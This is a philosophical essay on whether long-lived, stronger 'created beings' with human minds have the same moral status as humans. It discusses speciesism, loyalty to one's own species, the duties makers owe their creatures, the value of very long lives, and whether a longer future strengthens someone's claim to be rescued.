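Kagan (2015), in an earlier paper with the same title, argues that this fails to show that speciesism is a mere prejudice. His objection turns on two possible meanings of "like interests". If the phrase means interests that matter equally to the well-being of those who have them, the first premise has apparent counterexamples. Many people think the misery of an innocent prisoner matters more than the equal misery of a prisoner serving a just sentence for a terrible crime. Jaquet adds that most people also give extra weight to the interests of the worse off and of their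 own children. If the phrase instead means interests that are alike in every morally relevant way, the first premise avoids these counterexamples, but a speciesist can accept it and say that whether an interest belongs to a human is morally relevant. The second premise assumes that it isn't, which is what Singer was trying to prove.

In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer (2016) complains that Kagan misconstrues his argument. He means equal interests in the ordinary sense, and he thinks his principle can explain why we should punish the guilty, since punishment deters crime. Jaquet replies that the prisoner example is meant to show what many people believe, not that punishment is justified. They think deserved suffering matters less than undeserved suffering, which is inconsistent with giving equal weight to all equal interests.

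He also thinks the argument assumes what it is meant to prove, whichever way one reads it. Speciesists by definition deny that equal interests always count equally, so Singer can't start from that claim without support. He offers some support by arguing that humans differ in every measurable capacity, so if they are equal, their equality must be a rule about how to weigh their interests. But a rule covering only human interests would explain human equality just as well. Someone who adopted that narrower rule could treat every human as an equal and still not give the created being a painkiller.

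Jaquet therefore argues instead that we should give equal consideration to the equal interests of beings who differ only in merely biological properties, and that species membership is such a property. A biological property is one we have because we have a body, and it is merely biological if it implies nothing about the mind. Eye colour, sex and body shape are examples. A complex nervous system may not be merely biological, because the capacity to feel may depend on it. He supports the principle with familiar cases, such as the unfairness of neglecting someone's interests because she has dark skin, red hair or small feet.

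The philosopher James Rachels argued against speciesism using Eando Binder's story *The Teacher from Mars*, in which pupils on Earth mistreat a Martian teacher. He stressed that the teacher is as intelligent and sensitive as a human and differs only in having another kind of body. This is his closest case to the created beings, and it would hardly change if the teacher were one of them instead of a Martian.

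Strength is merely biological in this sense, because knowing that someone can lift 120 kilograms tells you nothing about what she thinks or feels. Lifespan is harder to classify. Jaquet considers two patients who need the same donated heart, Jim, who is 90, and Sam, who is 25. Most people think Sam has the stronger claim, which looks like a counterexample to the principle if age is merely biological. Jaquet answers that Sam's mind, like his body, has more years ahead of it, and that Sam has more to gain from the heart, so the two interests are not equal. A created being and a human of the same age would also have unequal interests in a heart, because the created being has more years ahead, so Jaquet's principle does not settle which of them should get it. The principle does settle the case of the broken arms, because an hour of pain is equally bad for both patients, however long each will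 live afterwards.

Some defenders of speciesism reply that being human is a social property, that of belonging to the human community. Jaquet points out that some humans live in complete isolation and are still human. The reply also would not exclude the created beings, because they could join the community. A speciesist can instead reject Jaquet's principle and hold that species is the one bodily property that counts. This is consistent, but the speciesist would have to explain why species counts when skin colour, sex and body shape do not, and which definition of species they are using.

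### Superman and modal personism

Kagan doubts that many people are speciesists. He asks his readers to imagine Lex Luthor trying to kill Superman with Kryptonite. Superman is in agony, and Kagan thinks hardly anyone would say his pain matters less because he isn't human. He says the same of E.T., the stranded alien in Steven Spielberg's film. Superman's case is relevant to this report because he has a recognisably human mind in a far stronger body.

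Superman may be too convenient an example. One reader of *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, a blog post about a lecture in which Kagan used the example, commented that Superman looks and behaves almost exactly like a human. The reader suggested that citing him to prove you aren't a speciesist is like citing a friend with a suntan to prove you aren't a racist. E.T. is a better case because he looks nothing like a human. Cushing reports in *Against "Humanism"* that the overwhelming majority of the students he asked thought killing E.T. would be as wrong as killing an innocent adult human. But Jaquet cites an experiment in which over half the participants would rescue a human before an equally intelligent alien. Kagan may therefore have misjudged what people believe, but the experiment doesn't show that the people who chose the human were right.

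Cushing also separates the view that species itself matters from the more modest view that species is a useful guide to mental capacities. The modest view is often sensible. Nobody needs to test a stranger's reasoning before treating him as a person, because knowing that he is human is enough evidence. But this view gives no reason to rank the created beings lower, because everyone would already know that their minds match human minds.

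Kagan's own explanation of ordinary attitudes is a view he calls modal personism, which gives the higher status to persons and to anyone who could have been a person but for some misfortune. The view is meant to explain why a human with very severe brain damage seems to count for more than an animal with a similar mind. Kagan says he is not confident that anyone can adequately defend it.

In *On 'Modal Personism'*, McMahan finds it arbitrary to give weight to a lost chance of becoming a person but none to a chance that is still open. But if open chances count, the view has consequences that few people would accept. A mature human foetus might have a higher status than a severely impaired adult, because it is closer to being a person. Dogs might qualify too. McMahan imagines a genetic treatment that grows new tissue in a dog's brain over several years until the dog is a person. With such a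 treatment, every dog could become a person, and modal personism would no longer explain what is special about being human.

He also argues that fewer humans would qualify than Kagan supposes. On McMahan's account of identity, each of us is essentially a conscious mind, so a body that never had the capacity for consciousness could not have been one of us. Most very severe impairments begin before consciousness does, so most of the people Kagan wants to protect could not have been persons.

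An ordinary created being is already a person, so under modal personism she has the same status as any adult human. The "could have been" clause would affect only created beings with severely damaged minds. Jaquet describes two women, Grace and Jane, with the same profound disability. Grace's came from an accident before birth and Jane's from her genes. If Jane could not have existed with different genes, she could never have been a person, and Kagan is inclined to think that her interests would then count for much less than Grace's. He doubts that a small genetic change would have produced a different individual. But the makers of created beings choose the genes, and the clause would give them an ugly incentive. A company that wanted workers with few moral claims could design the disability in from the start and then argue that these workers could never have been persons.

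Singer observes that Kagan's suggestion resembles a view common in natural law ethics, on which a being's interests count for more if typical adults of its species are persons. Typical adult created beings are persons, so this view doesn't rank them lower either. Judging anybody by what is typical of their species is also doubtful. In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan (2005) supposes that the doctrine of original sin is true, but that God has left one woman free of it, and that she has never heard of Jesus. Should she go to Hell because she belongs to a species that is normally sinful? Most people would expect a just God to look at the woman herself. Equally, if most created beings were cruel, that would be no reason to punish one who was kind.

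### Loyalty to one's own species

Bernard Williams makes a more promising case for favouring humans in his essay "The Human Prejudice", without claiming that they are better than anyone else. Grau (2016) explains and defends this case in *A Sensible Speciesism?*. Williams denies that there is any cosmic point of view from which humans, or anything else, could be important. He holds that humans matter more to other humans, and he sees nothing wrong with that.

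Williams's opponents think properties such as rationality and self-awareness are a firmer basis for moral status. Williams asks why those properties matter. If they matter because humans care about them, then humanity matters too, because humans also care about it. If they matter because a world with rational beings is simply better, he suspects his opponents of imagining that such properties are "being cheered on by the universe".

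Williams then imagines the arrival of aliens who are cleverer and morally better than humans, and who conclude that removing human prejudices, or humans, would improve the universe. He suspects that people who base status on personhood might end up collaborating with the aliens. Those who resisted would be acting from loyalty to their species, much as members of an ethnic group may resist being absorbed by a stronger one. He knows that lies and violence often go with ethnic loyalty, but he doesn't think this discredits every form of it.

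One objection is that a racist could say all of this about race. Williams argues that the two attitudes usually work differently. When challenged, racists tend to invent supporting reasons, such as claims about intelligence, whereas people who favour humans usually treat "it's a human being" as reason enough. Julian Savulescu objects that this is an accident of history, and that a racist could just as easily treat race as a basic reason. Grau replies that Williams was describing how people actually think, and that Williams admits favouring humans could still be a prejudice despite this difference.

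Williams also contrasts oppressed human groups with other animals. Oppressed humans, he says, eventually speak for themselves and demand their freedom, but other animals never will, so the only question about animals is how humans should treat them. The created beings would undermine this contrast, because they could speak for themselves from early childhood. They could also read Williams's essay and publish replies. He describes the "we" in his argument as people who discuss the question with others "who we hope will listen and reply", and assumes that all of them are human. If humans could hold that discussion with the created beings, it is unclear why the "we" should not include them.

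In Williams's simplest example, we are told only that there are human beings in a burning building, and we send all the help we can. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, test this by varying the case. If the humans inside are permanently unconscious, the urge to send everything is much weaker, which suggests that our first response depended on their being persons. If a permanently unconscious human is in one room and a kindly alien with all the capacities of a person is in another, they think you must save the alien. But if both are persons, they find it plausible that you may save the human. This leaves some room for loyalty to one's species, but only when choosing between persons.

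Pugh and colleagues compare this loyalty to loyalty within a family or a nation. Suppose two strangers are drowning on one side of a pier and your brother is drowning on the other. It seems permissible to save your brother, although you would normally have to save the two. Sharing a race with the one person would not justify the same choice. They conclude that loyalty requires a relationship worth valuing, and suggest that humans have one in the shared biological and cultural history through which they developed the capacities that make them persons. They describe the resulting reasons to favour other humans as very weak. These reasons apply only once we have met our stricter duties to all persons, and they concede that the idea may be speciesism by another name.

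McMahan doubts that species matters even this much. He places relationships on a spectrum, from that of parent and child, which matters a great deal, to shared membership of the animal kingdom, which nobody thinks matters. Belonging to the same species seems to him most like belonging to the same race, because it is purely biological and involves neither closeness nor shared values. Even if loyalty to our own species encourages people to care for the weakest humans, he thinks it harms animals much more than it helps those humans.

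Even if McMahan is too strict and humans may show one another some extra concern, this wouldn't lower the rank of the created beings. A lower rank would give everyone a reason to put them second, whereas a special relationship gives reasons only to those who are in it. McMahan gives the example of Martians, who would have no reason of their own to favour humans merely because humans are related to one another. A Martian lifeguard who saw a human and a created being in trouble would have no reason to swim to the human first.

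It also isn't clear that the relationship would exclude the created beings. If humans made them from human cells, they share the biological history that Pugh and colleagues appeal to. If humans raised them, they share the culture too. Jaquet argues that only the social side of parenthood matters, since it would be wrong to favor a biological child's interests over an adopted child's merely because of the genetic tie. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a society in which some members have no human ancestors and were built from raw materials as infants, but neither they nor their friends know this. They think it would be "a cruel moral mistake" to demote these people when their origins were discovered. The model of the nation would also include created beings who worked, paid taxes and voted alongside humans, because they would be compatriots.

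If humans may favour their own kind, created beings may too. Suppose a human and a created being are drowning at opposite ends of a beach, and every lifeguard rescues his or her own kind first. If nine lifeguards in ten are human, the human will be rescued first nine times in ten. But a being three times as strong as a human would make an excellent lifeguard, and if created beings came to hold nine jobs in ten, the created being would be rescued first nine times in ten. Anyone who defends the practice while most lifeguards are human should be willing to defend it when most are created beings.

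Most people would presumably prefer lifeguards who ignore what kind of being a swimmer is, because lifeguards hold a public post. A mother may save her own child first, but a lifeguard on duty should not choose whom to save by ancestry. Defenders of partiality sometimes say that giving your own group extra care wrongs nobody, so long as everyone else gets what they are owed. Cushing answers with the example of a white police officer who lets harmless speeders off with a warning, but only if they are white. No speeder has a right to be let off, yet this officer deserves less praise than one who fines every speeder.

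### What creatures owe their makers

The created beings would not exist if humans hadn't made them, and some people may feel that this gives humans a claim over them. Schwitzgebel and Garza call this the objection from existential debt. They imagine a robot with a fully human mind that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After a couple of years, its owner decides to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead. When the robot protests, he calls it an ingrate and says that it owes him its life and should be thankful for the time it has had.

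A similar argument has some appeal for humanely raised meat. A steer lives happily on lush hills, and the rancher would never have raised it if he hadn't planned to slaughter it, so the steer seems to benefit overall. Schwitzgebel and Garza are unsure whether this argument works for cattle, but they reject it for beings with human minds. They compare it to a case in which Ana and Vijay have a son who is happy for eight years. On his ninth birthday, the parents decide they would rather spend the money for his care on a boat. Nobody else can easily take him, so they kill him painlessly. The parents point out that they would never have had him if they had known they would be paying until he was 18, and that he had eight good years he would otherwise have missed.

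Everything the parents say in their defence may be true, but what they do to the boy is still an atrocity. Their mistake is to compare his life with no life at all. That comparison would also let parents sell a child or take one of his kidneys, as long as his life remained worth living. Once he exists, they have to compare what they do to him with what else they could do. Schwitzgebel and Garza say that parents who decide to have a child take on a responsibility they can't later undo, and that even if the child owes them something for his existence, they can't demand it from him.

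Suppose that a laboratory kills its created beings painlessly at 80. Its directors say that each of them has lived as long as a human does, and would have had no life at all without the laboratory. This is Ana and Vijay's defence applied to longer lives, and it would excuse taking 320 years from each being. The directors would have no better defence if they said that the beings are their legal property. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that lowering the status of a being with a human mind because it is legally property is about as odious as it was in human slavery.

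A milder version of the debt is more believable. Created beings might owe their makers what grown children often owe their parents, which is gratitude and perhaps some help in old age. But gratitude is compatible with equal status, and it is owed to particular people. If a scientist made a being at 40 and died at 80, the being would still have 360 of her 400 years to live. It is hard to see why she should spend them in debt to humans who had nothing to do with making her.

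Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that makers owe their creatures more than they owe human strangers. Anyone who deliberately brings such a being into existence must support it, or at least send it out with a fair chance of a satisfactory life. They compare the relationship to those between parent and child, employer and employee, and god and creature. They think employment is usually too weak a model. Parenthood fits best where the creature couldn't survive without its maker and grows up under the maker's influence, while a maker with great control over the creature's nature and surroundings is more like a god. People who buy or adopt such a being take on similar duties.

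Creators' duties to the beings they make are like loyalty to one's species in that they bind only some people and do not change anyone's moral status. But they favour the created beings, and they are probably stronger. Suppose a scientist sees her creation and a human stranger drowning and can save only one. If her duties are like a parent's, she may save her creation, because the weak tie between members of a species would hardly outweigh those duties.

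The comparison with parents fits less well because a created being lives so long. A human mother can expect to live until her children are middle-aged, about halfway through their lives, but the scientist of 40 would be there for only the first tenth of her creation's life. Someone else would have to take over any remaining duties, most obviously the society that allowed the work. Schwitzgebel and Garza hold that people who knowingly or negligently accept policies that harm artificial beings share responsibility for the harm.

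The makers choose many of their creature's features, and Schwitzgebel and Garza think they must not choose ones that doom it to pointless misery. This duty applies when the creature is designed, so the makers can't pass it on to anyone else. Extra strength seems unlikely to cause such misery. A life of 400 years is riskier, because no human mind has lasted that long, and the makers would all be dead before anyone found out whether it went well.

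## Would a mind stay human in a body that lasts four centuries?

By stipulation, nobody could tell from an exchange of letters whether a created being was human. This is easy to imagine for a being of 30, but a being of 300 would remember the 1730s, and her letters would soon mention them unless she was careful. She may reason and feel as humans do, but she has memories that no human could have, and she may see time, danger and other people differently. The case for giving created beings the same moral status as humans rested on their having human minds, so it matters whether those minds would stay human.

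Nobody has direct evidence, because the longest human life on record, Jeanne Calment's, lasted 122 years. Philosophers have had to rely on argument and fiction. *Value in Very Long Lives* (Greene, 2017) quotes one of them, Larry Temkin, who advises readers to take anything he or anyone else writes on the subject "with a large grain of salt".

### The Makropulos case

Bernard Williams, who also defended loyalty to one's species, wrote the best-known argument against very long life, "The Makropulos Case" (1973). It draws on a play by Karel Čapek. In Williams's telling, the heroine, Elina Makropulos, takes an elixir that keeps her at 42 for 300 years. At 342 she finds life empty, refuses another dose and dies. A created being with a 400-year lifespan would still have 58 years to live at that age.

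Williams thinks that this would happen to anyone eventually, however cheerful. He distinguishes conditional desires, which we have only on the assumption that we will be alive, from categorical desires, which give us a reason to stay alive. Wanting a tooth filled is conditional, since nobody lives for the sake of fillings. Wanting to finish a novel or see one's children grow up may be categorical. Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, reconstruct his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

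1. Given enough time, a person will satisfy or lose interest in every categorical desire she now has.
2. She will then either be intolerably bored or have new and different categorical desires.
3. If she is bored, she will have nothing to live for.
4. If her desires are all new, that later life will be too remote from what she cares about now to give her a reason to want it.
5. So she has no reason now to want to live beyond that time.

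The first premise rests on Williams's view that a person of a given character can find only a limited range of experiences meaningful. Elina has had all of hers. Greene points out that a life need only be long enough to use up that range, not endless. A life of 400 years might not be long enough, though an endless one certainly would be. Williams doesn't estimate how long it takes, and the figure of 342 comes from a playwright. If a project that gives life a purpose lasts 20 years, a human has time for three between the ages of 20 and 80, and a created being has time for 19 between 20 and 400. Whether anyone could care about 19 projects in succession is a question of psychology that we can't answer with this argument.

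Some projects would never run out. John Martin Fischer and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin give the example of someone who wants to read every novel in the world, while other people keep writing them. A created being who read one a week from the age of 20 would finish fewer than 20,000, probably fewer than the world's publishers bring out in a year. Shelly Kagan answers that such desires can lose their appeal without ever being satisfied. He thinks that after enough Picassos and Rembrandts, even a painting you haven't seen is no longer new in a way that can engage you.

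The philosopher John Martin Fischer had already replied to this in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad". Some pleasures are self-exhausting, such as climbing Everest, which most people would want to do once at most. Others, such as music, are repeatable and stay fresh if we leave enough time between them. A human who hears Beethoven's Ninth once a year from age 20 to 80 hears it about 60 times. A created being could hear it every six years from age 20 to 400 and hear it about 63 times.

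This shows that a long life could remain pleasant, but Williams can answer that pleasant things aren't always reasons to go on living. Someone who is going to be alive anyway can welcome a good dinner without it giving them a reason to stay alive. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin have a stronger argument from love and friendship. They say it would be absurd to claim that after some number of close relationships, another would add nothing to a person's life.

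Forgetting would also reduce boredom. Christopher Belshaw observes that his boredom at a twentieth *Hamlet* depends on remembering the other nineteen. Williams imagined a world of very long-lived people as one of "learning nothing and forgetting nothing", but created beings have human memories, so they would forget a great deal. Roy Perrett finds endlessly forgetting and repeating things "nauseating", because a person who keeps losing track of her progress never gets anywhere. That is a fair objection to living forever, but a created being who rereads *Middlemarch* at 250, having forgotten it since she was 40, is hardly worse off than a human of 70 who rereads a book from her teens.

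Forgetting might instead threaten her identity. If identity requires direct memory, a being of 350 who remembers nothing of being 30 is no longer the same person. A looser memory theory requires only an unbroken chain, in which she remembers being 300, at 300 she remembered being 250, and so on. David Lewis suggested that a man as old as Methuselah might be many persons with overlapping lives. Which theory is right could affect whether she should answer at 350 for a crime she committed at 30. None of these theories casts doubt on whether she is a person, because on each of them someone with a human mind is there throughout.

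The fourth premise, about new desires, has some intuitive support. McMahan imagines that you are 20, with an illness that will kill you within five years. A treatment would give you about sixty more happy years, but you would come to hate the sports you now like, lose touch with your friends and take up projects that seem bizarre to you today. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse. But the treatment changes you all at once, while a created being would change over centuries. Sophie-Grace Chappell compares a person's projects to the threads of a rope, each short but overlapping with the next. Marya Schechtman objects that someone can also lose her identity slowly, and nobody likes the thought of gradually becoming a fanatic.

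The premise proves too much because, as David Benatar points out, it implies that small children have no reason to grow up. Pereira and Timmerman write that one of them wanted to play professional soccer as a child and had no idea what being a philosopher involved, but that child still had good reason to live to adulthood.

More modest versions of the argument are more convincing. Hauskeller's *When Death Comes Too Late* (2021) defends Williams by claiming only that we might run out of things to live for, and that if we did, we would have died too late. That is as true of 80 years as of 400, though the danger is presumably greater at 400. Gorman concludes that some people might enjoy an immortal life, but that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. The created beings' makers would place this bet for them. The beings would risk less than Gorman's immortals, because the worst outcome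 is some dreary centuries instead of a dreary eternity. Giving them a shorter life would also be a gamble, since they might miss centuries that would have been good.

Thomas Nagel, who couldn't imagine tiring of life, wondered whether Williams was more easily bored than he was. Created beings' characters vary as much as ours, so a few might be weary at 150 and others still curious at 390. Even if Williams is right about some of them, his argument doesn't show that they share an outlook that sets them apart from humans.

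### Vulnerability and limited time

Martha Nussbaum worries instead that beings who were safe from death would lose much of what makes human life valuable. Her essay "Transcending Humanity" (1990) discusses the goddess Calypso's offer to Odysseus, in the *Odyssey*, of an ageless and deathless life with her. He chooses to sail home to his mortal wife, and readers tend to approve. Nussbaum thinks they are right, because human limits give human virtues their point. Homer's gods, for example, have no use for courage because they can't die.

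Fischer (1999) sets out a later version of the argument in *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire*. For Nussbaum, courage is a way of acting in the face of death. Moderation is managing one's appetites when excess can cause illness and eventually death. Justice and generosity are about sharing resources people need to live, such as food. If children could survive without parents, and citizens without a city, human relationships would become more optional and playful, like those of the gods.

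Fischer replies that people would still need courage to face things other than death, including terrible pain, disfigurement, financial ruin and separation from loved ones. Children who couldn't die would still need parents to protect them from harm. A failed marriage might matter even more to people who could be miserable about it indefinitely. Nussbaum had already allowed for some of this. First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life* quotes her as saying that courage requires "the risk of death or of serious damage", and many of Fischer's examples count as serious damage. She has since softened her view of immortality.

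Created beings are much closer to the mortal Odysseus than to the immortal Calypso. They can starve, drown or lose a child, and they all eventually die. Their strength would change which acts take courage. Pulling a drunk man off his victim takes courage for most humans but would take less for someone three times as strong, unless the drunk man was also a created being. They would still find some physical tasks hard, since a created weightlifter would struggle with 600 kilograms as a human champion struggles with 200.

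Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that human values depend on limited time. He claims that immortal beings would have no concept of loss, illness, harm or danger, and so could not value health or safety as we do. Nor, he says, could they make decisions in our sense, since our time is always limited when we decide. Greene answers that immortals might still prefer good things to come sooner, which would give them reasons to choose one thing before another. He also quotes Niko Kolodny's observation that small children care intensely about their parents' attention and learning new skills, although they have little grasp of their own mortality.

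As stated, Scheffler's argument doesn't apply to created beings, because their lives are still limited to 400 years. Fischer thinks that the parts of a life get some of their meaning from the whole, and *Holism, Particularity, and the Vividness of Life* (2022) argues that this doesn't fit his claim that immortal lives would be recognisably human. As stated, that worry doesn't apply to created beings either, because a 400-year life is still a whole with an ending.

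There could still be a difference of degree. Richard Wollheim thought that for someone who never died, choosing between two things would become choosing which to do first. This would be partly true of created beings. A human who becomes a surgeon usually gives up the chance to be a carpenter, whereas a created being could practice surgery for 50 years and then make furniture for 50 more. Only some choices would get easier, because a daughter is five for just one year, however long her mother lives, and a human friend won't be alive to visit in a century.

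Scheffler also thinks we understand our lives as a series of stages, each with its own tasks. If created beings grew up at the human rate, the first 20 years would be a quarter of a human's life but only a twentieth of theirs. Almost all the rest of their lives would be healthy adulthood. This longer adulthood is probably the largest change in the shape of their lives, and it would happen even if they never got bored.

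### Risk, work, marriage and fear

Created beings might not be more careful than humans, even though they would have more years to lose. At the age of 30, a one in 10,000 chance of death reduces a human's expected life by about two days and a created being's by about two weeks, so the created being has a much better reason to refuse a ride on a motorbike. But people don't reliably reason this way. Young humans are generally more reckless than old ones, despite having more years left.

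Created beings would also be exposed to danger for longer. Fischer reports one expert's rough guess that humans who never aged or fell ill would live about 6,000 years on average before dying by accident or murder. If the risk were the same every year, about 1.3 per cent of people would die this way by age 80, and about 6.5 per cent by 400. The guess may well be optimistic, and if the average were 1,500 years, the figures would be about 5 and 23 per cent. Long life would therefore not make created beings feel invulnerable if they noticed how many of their friends died this way.

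They would have time to become extremely good at their work. A violinist of 300 might have practised for longer than any human has lived. She might also be stuck in her ways, and a young colleague might wait a century for her chair in the orchestra. Others would change careers often, and might take any one job less seriously than a human would.

Marriage would depend heavily on whom they married. Two created beings who married at 30 and stayed together would be married for 370 years, and many might well prefer a shorter commitment. A created being who married a human of her own age would be a widow at 80. She could have seven 50-year marriages to humans, one after another, and live another 20 years. She might grow detached, as Elina did, or decide to befriend only created beings. Elina may have become cold as much from outliving everyone she loved as from having exhausted her character. If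 so, created beings who had one another for company would have less to fear from a long life than she did.

The effect of strength on fear is harder to predict, because it depends on how strong one is compared with a possible attacker. Women are more likely than men to tell pollsters that they feel unsafe walking alone at night, and the average difference in strength is probably part of the reason. A created being in a human town might hardly think about assault, except by someone with a weapon, but in a town of created beings she would have about as much to fear as a human does among humans. Two equally strong beings could therefore develop quite different outlooks, depending on which town they grew up in.

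### Capacities and outlook

Susan Levin, a critic of radical human enhancement, asks whether its advocates hope for superior versions of us or for another sort of being. Malanowski and Baima (2022), in *Human Nature and Aspiring the Divine*, relate this to whether such beings would be better at the things we already do or would do things of a completely different nature. The created beings fit the first description. At 300 they would still work, quarrel and fall in love, with more experience than we have.

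A person's capacities are what she can think, feel and do, and her outlook is what she cares about, fears and expects. The stipulation that created beings have human minds can hold for capacities. Nothing in Williams, Nussbaum or Scheffler suggests that a 300-year-old would have lost the ability to reason, love or keep a promise, or gained an ability that humans lack. The stipulation is less likely to hold if ageing eventually damages minds in ways that good health can't prevent, and nobody knows whether it would. The stipulation probably fails for outlook, to a degree that ranges from barely at all in a being of 30 to a good deal in some beings of 300.

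A different outlook would not change someone's moral status. On the psycho-social view, psychological differences could matter to moral status, unlike differences in strength, but outlooks already vary enormously among humans without affecting it. A monk who has made his peace with death, a gambler who never thinks about next week and a widow of 95 who has buried all her friends see the world very differently. They have the same moral status because all three can care about things, whatever those things are, and answer for what they do.

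The hardest case would be a being like Elina, who no longer cares about anything. A follower of Rawls might say that she has lost her conception of the good, and with it one of the two capacities that make her a person. But people with severe depression may also want nothing for months, and killing them is no less wrong. Greene notes that treatment can restore their desires without turning them into someone else, which suggests that the capacity was there all along. If some created beings lost that capacity permanently at 342, their condition would resemble advanced dementia in humans. It would raise questions about those individuals at that age, but not about a created being of 30.

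An outlook can affect what is good for someone. If Nussbaum is right, a being who had never been in danger would miss one form of human excellence, but so does a human who has led a sheltered life, and nobody thinks it less wrong to harm him. IEET's *We Can Flourish as More than Human* describes Nussbaum's test of whether lives are going well, which is based on what people are able to do and even to desire. The test might give unfamiliar results for created beings. A secure job for life is a good thing to offer a human of 20, but for a created being of the same age it might mean 380 years in the same job, and it would be kinder to offer her one she could leave.

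## Does a longer life give someone a stronger claim to be saved?

Equal moral status doesn't settle every choice between two people. If a human and a created being are both in the water and a lifeboat has room for only one more, the crew still have to choose. The created being will usually have far more years left to live, which seems to be a reason to save them, but the human will usually have lived far fewer years, which seems to be a reason to save the human instead.

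### How bad is it to die?

Epicurus argued that death can't harm us, because while we exist it hasn't come, and once it comes we no longer exist. The usual reply is the deprivation account, on which death harms people by taking away good life they would otherwise have had. In *Killing and Equality*, McMahan (1995) makes the badness of a death proportional, other things being equal, to the net good the person's future would have contained. That future is the one the person would actually have had, so a human who dies of a heart attack at 80, and would have died of something else within a year, loses at most a year, although a created being of his age would have had another 320.

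The account explains the reaction Schwitzgebel and Garza expect to their example of the twins, the woman of 80 with ten years left and the artificial twin with a thousand. If all the years would be equally good, the artificial twin would lose a hundred times as much by dying. The example comes from their reply to the objection that artificial beings matter less because someone could copy them. They accept that copying might make a death less tragic, for example if a being split into five and one died ten minutes later. But an artificial being might also have more to lose than any human, so they see no general reason to value such lives less.

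The twin's loss may be less than a hundred times the woman's, however. McMahan gives less weight to a lost good if the person who dies has only weak psychological connections to the later self who would have enjoyed it, and less still if she has little desire for it now. This is how he explains the common belief that a newborn's death is less bad than an older child's, although the newborn loses more years. A created being of 100 may have little in common with herself at 390. If, for illustration, each future year counts for one per cent less than the year before, 50 years come to about 39 full years and 300 years to about 95, so the longer future is worth 2.4 times as much instead of six times. At that rate no future could be worth more than 100 full years, and the twin would lose only about ten times as much as the woman.

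McMahan also thinks death can make the years before it worse by making hard work pointless. A created being might train for 60 years for a project that takes another hundred. If she died just before starting, she would have wasted more effort than most humans put into a whole career.

### Is it worse to kill someone with more to lose?

If killing were wrong in proportion to the harm it did, murdering a created being of 30, who loses 370 years, would be more than seven times as wrong as murdering a human of 30, who loses 50.

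McMahan tests this idea on humans. He imagines soldiers entering a village, where one shoots Young, who is 20, and another shoots Old, who is 90. Most people think the killings are equally wrong, even if Old had only weeks to live. They think the same when the victims differ in wealth, intelligence or cheerfulness. McMahan later called this view the equal wrongness thesis. As he states it in *Challenges to Human Equality* (2008), it covers all wrongful killings of persons, so it would cover the created beings too.

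McMahan considers several ways of explaining away the intuition that killing Young and killing Old are equally wrong. One is that people may be judging the killers rather than the killings. To test this, he makes Young's killer a sadist and Old's a reluctant man who fears his comrades' mockery. The reluctant man is less wicked, but McMahan still finds the two acts equally wrong. Another is that both killings may be so terrible that nobody notices the difference between them. But if wrongness depended on harm, shooting a man who had weeks to live would not be so terrible.

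McMahan thinks a bystander who could stop only one of the soldiers should save Young, but he denies that this shows killing Young is the greater wrong. He imagines someone who can stop either a terrorist bomb that will kill fifty people or an accidental gas explosion that will kill fifty others and slightly injure a few more. It is reasonable to stop the gas explosion, although only the terrorist is doing anything wrong. We decide what to prevent mainly by the consequences, and that is a poor guide to which act is more wrong.

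His own explanation separates the value of a life from the worth of the person living it. The value of a life is how good its contents are for that person, which varies greatly. On his account, everyone whose mental capacities exceed a certain threshold has equal worth. The wrongness of killing a person depends on this worth, but how bad death is must depend on value, because death can be good for someone who faces nothing but agony, however great her worth.

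A created being can therefore suffer a worse death than a human without having a higher status. The years someone has left would also be a strange basis for status, because they decrease with age. A created being would outrank a 30-year-old human until she was 350, and rank below one after that.

The equal wrongness thesis is disputed. *Killing, wrongness, and equality* argues that whether it is permissible to kill an innocent person depends partly on the person's age. Karhu, in *Not All Killings Are Equally Wrong*, calls McMahan a prominent defender of the thesis, but McMahan wrote in 2008 that he had neither endorsed nor challenged it, only assumed it for the sake of argument. McMahan also admits that he can't explain why the amount of harm should stop mattering when the harm is death. The amount does matter for pain, since torturing someone for an hour is worse than hurting him moderately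 for ten minutes.

Still, the created beings don't make the thesis harder to believe. If Young loses 60 years and Old loses three weeks, Young loses about a thousand times as much, and anyone who thinks those killings are equally wrong can hardly object to a ratio of seven to one.

McMahan extends the thesis to some failures to rescue. He thinks wantonly letting Old die, when one could easily save him, is as wrong as wantonly letting Young die. By the same reasoning, a lifeguard who idly watched a created being of 399 drown would act as wrongly as one who idly watched a human of 20 drown. A longer future could strengthen someone's claim only when the rescuer can't save everyone.

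### One place in the boat

Suppose the human in the water is 30, with 50 years ahead of him, and the created being is 100, with 300 ahead of her.

If the crew want to save as many years of life as possible, they should take the created being. McMahan partly supports this reasoning. He imagines a runaway train that will kill hundreds of people unless someone diverts it onto one of two side tracks, with Young trapped on one and Old on the other. Diverting the train is permissible, and he thinks it is better to send it towards Old, who has less to lose. But McMahan reports that many liberals would toss a coin even then, because they think equality requires giving both people the same chance.

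Others would ask how much life each person has already had. In *Intergenerational Equity*, the health economist Alan Williams (1997) describes the feeling that everyone is entitled to a "fair innings", a normal span of healthy life that people often put at 70 years. On this view, people who die before then have been cheated, and any years after it are borrowed time. The human should therefore be saved, because he has had 30 years and the created being has had 100. But "normal" could also mean normal for each kind of being. In that case the created being should be saved, because she has had 25 per cent of her span and the human has had 37.5 per cent of his.

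We need to consider many rescues to see how these rules would treat the two groups in the long run. Suppose births are steady and everyone who isn't in an accident lives out a full span, so every age is equally common within each group. If accidents put random pairs of humans and created beings in the water, the rules would produce the following results.

| Rule | Saved in this case | How often the human is saved in random pairs |
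|---|---|---|
| Save the most years | Created being (300 years against 50) | 1 time in 10 |
| Equal chances | Whoever wins the toss | 5 times in 10 |
| Save whoever has lived fewer years | Human (30 against 100) | 9 times in 10 |
| Save whoever has had the smaller share of a normal span | Created being (25% against 37.5%) | 5 times in 10 |

A general policy of saving the most years would have harsh consequences. Suppose a firefighter must enter a burning building. A 30-year-old human would have a 3 in 1,000 chance of dying, and a stronger created being of the same age would have a 1 in 1,000 chance. But the created being has more years left to live, so the expected loss is 0.37 years for the created being and 0.15 for the human. A fire chief who wanted to lose as few years as possible would send the human, who is three times as likely to die.

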